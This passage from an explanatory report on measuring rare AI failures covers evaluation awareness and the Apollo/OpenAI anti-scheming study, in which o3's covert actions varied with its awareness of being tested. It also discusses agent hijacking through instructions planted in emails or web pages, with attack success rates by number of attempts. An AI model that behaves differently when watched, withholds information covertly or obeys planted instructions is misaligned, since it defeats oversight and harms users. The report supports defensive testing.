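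If one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind the test did not cover, the tester can't guarantee a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, however good the results on the other prompts are. No useful M exists, either, for someone who looks for a failing prompt and then sends only that one.

### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways the tester doesn't notice but the model does. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. When comparing one test example with one real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

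A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, reports evidence that it does. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the reasoning show more awareness of testing, and more common when they made it show less. Part of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

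Testing can underestimate the rate of a rare failure if the model recognises test prompts and behaves differently on them. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 times when it treats a prompt as real and once in a million times when it treats it as a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and never mistakes real use for a test, the measured failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, while the rate in real use is about 91 times higher.

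Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using prompts from real conversations, with the users' permission. They can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest failure probability among real queries and updating the forecast as use grows. This would reduce the mismatch between test and use, but the first real failures might happen before the forecast predicts them.

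## When users are trying to cause the failure

Attackers look for inputs that make a system fail and then use them, however improbable those inputs are in ordinary use. This differs from the load on a beam, which does not depend on where the beam is weak. The limit M × p_test from the previous section does not cover attackers, because M has no useful upper bound when they choose the inputs.

Webb and colleagues accept that their splitting method may not suit cases where users are trying to cause the failure. It can miss the failures that matter to an attacker if their probability is below P_min, or exactly zero because they lie on a surface with no volume.

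### Random noise and chosen changes

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues compared how networks respond to random and to deliberately chosen changes in images. They divided three collections of small images into two-class problems, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and trained a network for each problem. For each image, they used the gradient to look for a small change that made the network err. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the chosen one. They ran a similar test on two public networks for ImageNet photographs.

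The table shows their results for test images. The last three columns give the share of successfully attacked images that the network also misread after at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

| Images | Input values | Attack succeeds | Random, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
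| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues explain the gap by the number of input values, n, because a random change of length δ moves an image only about δ/√n in any one direction. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so a random change ten times as long as the chosen one typically moves the image less than a fifth of the way to the boundary. They prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, the share of random changes of length up to δ that cross it is at most

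½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Random changes cause errors in real networks more often than the flat-boundary model predicts. For CIFAR-10 and random changes up to ten times as long as ε, a flat boundary would give an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per change, so 2,000 changes would reveal an error on about one image in 30,000. The researchers found errors on 41% of images. This may be because some of the boundaries bend towards the image. The attack may also have overestimated ε, because it searched along a single gradient direction. If the nearest error were typically at about 60% of the distance the attack found, a flat boundary would produce roughly the measured rate.

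The researchers also show that a gap between the data and the boundary hides the weakness from random tests. In one model, the points of two classes fill two half-balls whose flat sides face each other. If the flat sides touch, random noise changes the classifier's answer at a rate that stays well above zero however many inputs there are. With any fixed gap between them, the rate falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows, although most points still have an error a short distance away. A margin only a few times larger than δ/√n is therefore enough to pass a random-noise test, but an attacker can cross it with a change much shorter than the noise.

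On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images left the networks about as vulnerable to attack as before and made them much less accurate.

### A few attackers among many users

Most deployed systems have both ordinary users and attackers. Suppose an ordinary user meets a failure with probability 10⁻⁹, one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker succeeds one time in ten. The overall failure rate is

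0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.0001 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Attackers cause 99.99% of these failures. Making the system a thousand times safer for ordinary users would reduce the overall rate by only about 0.01%. Ordinary users would cause half of the failures only if attackers were as rare as one user in 100 million.

A tester could use the methods in this report to measure the 10⁻⁹ rate for ordinary users accurately and still know almost nothing about the overall rate. The overall rate depends on how many users attack and how often they succeed, and both can change quickly. If someone publishes an attack that works nine times in ten, the overall rate rises to 9 × 10⁻⁵ even with no new attackers, while the rate for ordinary users stays the same.

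### Retries and fixed attack procedures

Some probabilities remain well defined even when the user is hostile. If an attacker sends the same prompt to a language model n times, and each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 10⁻⁴, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance reaches 95% after about 30,000 tries. Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from a fixed prompt are still useful here, because an attacker needs 1/p tries on average. To keep the chance of success below 1% over 10,000 tries, a developer needs p below about 10⁻⁶.

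But an attacker can also change the prompt. An attacker who kept sending Llama-3.1-8B the original xenophobia request would need about eight million tries on average to succeed, given the failure probability that Angell and colleagues estimated. Sending each of their 25 rewordings once would succeed at least 28% of the time, even though nobody designed those rewordings as attacks.

A tester can also measure the success rate of a fixed attack procedure. Many automated attacks involve chance, for example because a program generates its attempts at random. Once the tester fixes the program, the number of attempts it may make, the target model and the judge, the program's randomness gives the attack a definite probability of success. Other testers can repeat the measurement, and counting successes is usually enough to estimate the probability because the success rates are high.

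### How success grows with the number of attempts

Several organisations have published such measurements for agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone places instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average attack success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a later model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, where the agent operates a graphical interface. The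 last column of the table shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first.

| Model | Source | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
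| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.99% |

With additional safeguards, the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without those safeguards.

The success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts because p varies from case to case. Some attacks work often and others hardly ever, so the easy cases succeed in the first few attempts and the hard ones remain. A tester who uses a single average p to extrapolate to many attempts can therefore badly overestimate the success rate.

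The measured success rates also don't determine the rate after more attempts. Suppose that 60% of the Opus 4.5 cases have an 8% chance of success per attempt and the other 40% can never succeed. The success rates would be 4.8% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 60% after 100, close to the published figures. If the other 40% instead had a chance of one in 1,000 per attempt, the rates would be 4.8%, 34% and 64%, which fit about equally well. But after 10,000 attempts, the success rate would still be 60% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

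Not all developers publish results by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic did so for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on GPT-5.5. Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

### Why the figures do not cover new attacks

CAISI's experiment also shows that one attack's measured success rate can be a poor guide to how well other attacks will work. The strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated office environment. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks in that environment to develop new attacks specifically for this model, and tested them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other environments they weren't designed for.

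The 11% was a good estimate of how often the old attack worked. A larger sample or better estimator would not have brought it closer to 81%, because the new attack was not in the distribution being sampled. The estimate in the importance sampling example also missed a failure region, but here an attacker is looking for that region.

The same applies when every attempt fails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case where 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. If those attempts were independent draws from one distribution, the success rate of further draws would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence. To Willison, developers' efforts to train models against such attacks appeared to have made the attacks much harder. But he warned that the failed attempts were no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he advised against using such systems where an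 attack could cause irreversible damage.

Testers can reduce the problem by paying or inviting people to invent attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A contest like this samples attacks that skilled people can think of, so it is closer to real attacks than a fixed list is. Its results still may not hold for next year's attackers, who can start from everything the contestants found.

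Fixed attacks are better suited to comparing models. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external prompt injection benchmark. That ranking applies to the attacks in the benchmark, but new attacks can follow. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, and testers then developed new ones for it.

### The same argument about terrorism

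Security analysts had a similar dispute after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security needed to decide which targets to protect, and several methods in use calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes one such method, from 2006.

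Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that multiplying them ignores their correlations. Attackers may prefer targets that are easy to hit, for example, so threat and vulnerability tend to rise together. Cox also argued that the formula can't show how best to divide a defence budget. He favoured two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

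In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of the risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can react to the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero.

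Even a secret analysis can lead to a bad decision if the attacker learns something the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their numbers. In the last column, the attacker picks A if both attacks would work and does nothing if neither would.

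| Defence | Attacker can check neither | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can check neither, B is the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender should concentrate on it. If the attacker can check B, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn that B would fail and switch to A, so the moderate defence is better. A defender who does not know what the attacker can check could choose the defence with the smallest worst case, which is again the moderate one. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, which needs a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate.

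They also warn against reading too much into past success rates. In another invented example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, even though both well-trained and less skilled attackers are about twice as successful with B. The well-trained attackers mostly chose A, where they succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 91% on the few occasions when they tried B. The less skilled attackers mostly chose B, where they succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 5% for A. Strengthening the defences against A would push both groups towards the attack that works better for them. Success rates from a contest against language models could mislead in the same way if the best contestants concentrated on particular models or tasks.

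Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already account for the terrorists' knowledge, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

An analyst can assign a probability to an attack as a degree of belief, as the calculation with one attacker per 10,000 users does. That calculation correctly shows that attackers are the main concern, but its result is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, and it may stop being true once the developer acts on it. Robust optimisation avoids the guesses, but the defender still has to list the possible attacks, so it would not protect against an attack that nobody had thought of.

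Analysts of AI misuse have returned to the probabilistic approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models that divide a cyberattack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they cause. The numbers come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. The models represent uncertainty, unlike the simple product formula, but they still depend on someone's estimate of what attackers will do.

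### Guarantees for the worst case

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a defined set, so it holds whether an input arises by chance or is chosen by an attacker. Formal verifiers such as DeepPoly provide such guarantees for small changes to an image, but with the computational demands and undecided cases described earlier.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a method in 2019, called randomised smoothing, that obtains a guarantee from random noise. It replaces the classifier with a vote: the system classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives some other answer on a share p of noisy copies, with p below one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

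σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

can alter the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

This is the FORM formula in reverse, using p to calculate the distance. Unlike FORM, smoothing doesn't have to assume a flat boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

The guaranteed distance grows slowly with the number of noisy copies tested. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, p is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and the distance is 3.4σ. If a million copies all get the same answer, the distance is still only 4.5σ. Importance sampling or subset simulation might measure a smaller p with fewer copies, but if they missed a failure region, the guarantee would be false.

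Sutton and colleagues criticise noise-based methods, including smoothing, because the number of samples needed to find even one error near a vulnerable image can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This is a strong objection to using noise to look for weaknesses in the original network. It is a weaker objection to smoothing, which does not need to find such errors because its guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network. However, smoothing needs thousands of runs for every answer, and a network usually classifies noisy images less accurately than clean ones. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but reduces accuracy.

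All of these guarantees cover only the changes in the defined set. An attacker who rotates an image or sticks something on a traffic sign may make a far larger change than the set allows. For language models, even defining the set is hard. If an attacker can replace any three tokens in a 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the set already contains about 2 × 10¹⁹ prompts, and real attackers write whole prompts of their own.

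Developers can more easily guarantee limits on what a successful attack can do. Brown and Cox recommend spending less effort on predicting where attackers will strike and more on building systems that keep working or recover quickly. If the access controls work, an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whatever prompt it receives. This restriction also makes the agent less useful, because it cannot delete the database when a user has a good reason to ask.
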